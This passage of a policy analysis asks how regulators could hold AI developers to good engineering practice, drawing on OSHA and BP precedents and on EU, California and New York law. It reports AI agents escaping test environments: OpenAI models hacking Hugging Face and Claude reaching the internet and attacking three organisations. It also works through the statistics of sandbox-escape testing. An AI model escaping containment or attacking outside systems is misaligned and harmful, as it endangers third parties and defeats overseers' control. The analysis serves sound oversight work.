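Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, which would have almost no downside for them. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a rare case of a developer tracing harm to a particular practice,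 and checking such environments would be a good candidate for an accepted practice.

Pachocki had already conceded the main point by listing four weaknesses of perplexity, including that it misses advances outside pretraining and that laboratories use different test data. He and Kaplan still disagree about where dangerous abilities come from. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates them and later training draws them out, so the limit should apply to pretraining. Kaplan thinks a limit has to cover the finished model.

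OpenAI's history gives some support to each. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the large gains of that period came from later training. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has fallen quickly, and the breakthroughs in mathematics came over the same period.

Kaplan's alternatives have problems too. He would track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the capabilities of finished models depends on benchmarks, which become less useful over time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on one of them, MMLU, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately,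 and companies have stopped reporting it. The evaluation group METR describes the general difficulty in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Pachocki's best argument is that perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2, while other tests have fallen out of use.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its figures, because the test text is the company's own code. Microsoft's AI chief objected that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and score every company's pretrained model on it. It would have to divide the loss by the number of characters in the text, since each company splits text into tokens differently. A model would still have an advantage if its training data resembled the collection.

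In the dispute over BP's relief valves, the engineers disagreed about the limit on inlet pressure drop, but they all knew what that quantity was and roughly how to calculate it. AI developers have a harder problem because they have not yet agreed on which quantity to limit.

### Is a body of practice forming?

The best argument that AI risk assessment has an accepted body of practice comes from the history of the PSM standard. OSHA based the standard on voluntary frameworks that were much alike, though few plants followed them fully. AI developers also have voluntary frameworks, which share a core of capability thresholds and testing. RAGAGEP has never required everyone to use the same number, as BP showed in court.

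The companies are also starting to organise. On 29 September 2026 the heads or presidents of six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they have since committed to hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026 and having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Pachocki and Kaplan have each published figures that their companies used to keep secret, to help the industry agree on a measure.

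The argument against starts from the same history. API set its 3 percent limit in 1963, 27 years before it published its framework for managing process hazards. When the framework called for companies to maintain their relief valves properly, they could look up what "properly" meant in existing technical codes. AI developers have written their frameworks before the technical codes. Their auditors will be able to confirm that a control exists, but will have no accepted figure to compare it with.

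The voluntary accord on AI standards has deadlines that are easy to check, but each company decides what its "minimum internal standards" contain. President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A developer's safety framework is also only an internal standard, and OSHA would not accept it as good practice on that basis alone.

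For now the second argument is stronger, at least for anything an engineer would test. The first is probably right about management, since a developer that released a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, or without any written framework, would already look out of step with its competitors. Whether developers also converge on technical content should become clearer after January. The companies' announced commitments do not include publishing their minimum standards, and until the companies publish them, outsiders cannot tell whether the six sets have anything in common.

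## Could an inspector hold an AI developer to good practice today?

An inspector could hold a developer to its own written promises, but to little else. California already penalises large developers that depart from the safety practices they publish, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union goes further. It expects developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" methods, and its officials can test those models. But no law gives an inspector a published practice specific enough to show that a particular safety test was too weak.

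### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to RAGAGEP. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and requires developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not name the protocols. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply some other way. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

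The Code's glossary defines two benchmarks. A "best practice" is what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The Code requires at least the state of the art for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risks.

Taken literally, the Code's state-of-the-art requirement is stricter than RAGAGEP. An employer can satisfy OSHA by doing what engineers generally accept as good. If every AI developer adopted the same test, that test would become best practice, and the state of the art would by definition be more advanced. The Code does, however, allow a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk.

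The developer chooses its methods, as an employer does under OSHA's rule. But the Code also requires the developer to keep a justification for each choice and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. OSHA does not require employers to document all their engineering judgements.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The penalty clause, published online as the European Commission's *Article 101*, caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million, compared with the $7,000 fine BP paid over its firewater system.

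California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law requires each company to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

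The law therefore only requires a company to describe how it treats outside practice. A company could probably comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against using it. But the company must also implement its framework, so it has to do what it says it does. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

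New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a court could have asked what a reasonable developer would do, and practice outside the company would have been evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. Her announcement described a duty to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

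| | European Union | California | New York (due January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the practice | The developer, which must justify its choice | The developer | The developer |
| Duty towards outside practice | Follow it, to at least the state of the art | Describe it, then follow the company's own framework | Much the same as California |
| Who checks | The AI Office | The Attorney General; a state emergency office receives reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General sues |
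| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### A citation, step by step

Suppose the United States had a clause modelled on OSHA's, under which developers had to document that their safety tests comply with recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices. A developer wants to know whether its new agent can break out of the closed computer environment in which it works. Staff let the agent try ten times, see no escape, record that it lacks the ability and release it. An inspector then follows the steps in OSHA's 2016 memorandum:

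1. She checks that the clause covers the model. It does.
2. She asks which practice the developer selected, and in which edition. The developer gives her its own testing manual, which calls for ten attempts. The staff followed it.
3. The manual is an internal standard, so she has to assess whether it represents generally accepted good practice.
4. She drafts a citation saying that the developer failed to document compliance with good practice, "such as", and now needs the name of a published document that applies to this test.

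The citation stops at step 4. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, but not how many times it should run a test. The EU's Code comes closer. It mentions "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power, but only as examples of what may show that an evaluation is sound, and it gives no number. OSHA would treat such a recommendation like a "should".

The inspector could try arithmetic instead. Ten failures in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one escape, a tester needs enough attempts, n, to satisfy this condition, where r is the true success rate:

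(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one escape, a test needs 149 attempts if the agent escapes 2 percent of the time and 2,995 if it escapes 0.1 percent of the time. The missing clause would need to set only two numbers, the lowest escape rate a test must detect and the confidence it must reach. Until somebody sets them, the developer can answer that ten attempts suit its purposes, and that OSHA lets companies write internal standards where no published practice exists. A judge who had read the BP decision would also ask how the developer was supposed to know how many attempts were enough.

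If the developer's manual calls for 200 attempts and its staff ran ten, the inspector needs no outside benchmark, because the developer broke its own procedure. California's Attorney General could probably bring that case today if the developer's published framework contained the figure. Few lawyers would advise including it, because the developer could then be held to it. They might advise a refinery against writing rules stricter than the code for the same reason.

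The AI Office would achieve more with the original facts. It could ask why the developer thought ten attempts were enough, then run 200 of its own, which would very probably produce an escape if the true rate were 2 percent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request the same access to a model as the developer's employees have and require the developer to switch off logs of what the officials do. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings.

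Officials could therefore show that the developer's conclusion was wrong. To fine it for the weak test, they would also have to find that it had infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, which would probably mean arguing that ten attempts fell below the state of the art. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide that. Marta Ziosi, a co-author of the memo, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code.

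### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) Some of the requests concerned safety, security and external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

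More serious cases may follow. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

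These cases may be decided on whether the Act applies at all, before anyone considers the state of the art. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the EU market. The PSM standard has no such gap, because it applies once a process contains enough of a dangerous chemical, whether or not the company has sold anything.

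The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had asked for 100, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But they expected the systemic risk duties to cover only 5 to 15 developers, so 40 people would be nearly three per company even if there were 15.

### Evaluators inside the companies

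Outsiders let in by developers may be the people best placed to notice a weak test. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

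OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A bank examiner checks a bank against rules on capital and lending that the bank did not write, but the embedded evaluators have no such rules. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete. Apollo Research tests for scheming, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. These methods produce measurements, but there is no accepted limit to compare them with. The evaluators can check whether a company kept to its own framework and whether its claims match what they find. Beyond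 that, they have to rely on their own judgement of what counts as good testing.

That judgement could still become a source of accepted practice. METR works at both companies, so its staff can see which testing practices the two share and which only one of them follows. OpenAI complained that no laboratory could see this on its own. How much of this reaches the public depends on the redactions.

When the European Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model, its 2026 regulation requires it to consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that knows a company's systems well because it works there may therefore look less independent to the regulator. The AI Office has been consulting experts on what independence and qualifications to require of the external evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. The Code lets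 a developer go without an external evaluator if an early search finds nobody qualified, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Should the law include a good-practice clause?

There is a case for waiting until standards exist. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management, so a clause requiring those practices could force companies to adopt flawed ones. A company also deserves to know what the law requires before it is fined.

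The chemical industry's history is evidence against waiting, however. Before 1992, refineries had a good voluntary framework that many had not put into practice. API's working group never agreed on how to analyse a relief valve with a high inlet pressure drop, so a regulator that had waited for an agreement would still have had nothing to enforce. The EU has tried a version of this approach for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring. It has postponed the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, largely because the standards were late.

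The alternative is to write an open clause now and let later standards define what it requires. ARI wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. Eder and colleagues propose a process for the EU in which anyone, including academics and civil society groups, could submit a method. The AI Office would assess whether developers could feasibly use it, whether its benefit justified the burden, and whether outsiders could verify the claims made for it. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, adds a register of qualifying methods. If the register gave a minimum success rate and a confidence level for escape tests, the inspector would have the benchmark she needs to complete her citation.

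OSHA's experience suggests that such a clause works well where the codes are clear, as with the relief devices set to open above a heat exchanger's maximum pressure. An AI clause would start with almost no clear codes, so for its first years it would mainly require companies to record which methods they chose and why. That requirement would be useful, since BP was finally found at fault over missing paperwork.

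The clause could also weaken the standards. API softened its 3 percent limit from "shall" to "should" in 1994, two years after OSHA's rule gave such words legal weight. There is no evidence that the rule caused the change, but a committee of AI developers would have the same reason to prefer "should". The Code's definition of best practice does not guard against this, because it depends on what developers accept. Letting outsiders propose methods, as Eder and colleagues suggest, would be a sensible safeguard.

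A stricter approach would make each developer prove that its model is safe enough before releasing it. The EU's Code already requires much of this from its signatories. They must explain in detail to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and they may not proceed if the risks are unacceptable.

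This would probably have changed the result on BP's relief valves, because BP would have had to defend its own 7 percent limit. It would probably also change the result on the escape test, because the developer would have to explain why ten attempts were enough.

But somebody still has to judge the explanation. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates for the ammonia store differed so widely that a company that needed a low number could probably have found an honest analyst to produce one. An open letter that Uuk describes similarly complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and it calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A regulator that can run the test 200 times itself is in a much better position than OSHA was when it relied on BP's figures for its valves. A regulator can run such tests for escapes from a test environment, but for a risk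 that nobody can safely reproduce, such as help with a biological weapon, it would have to rely on indirect tests and the developer's argument.
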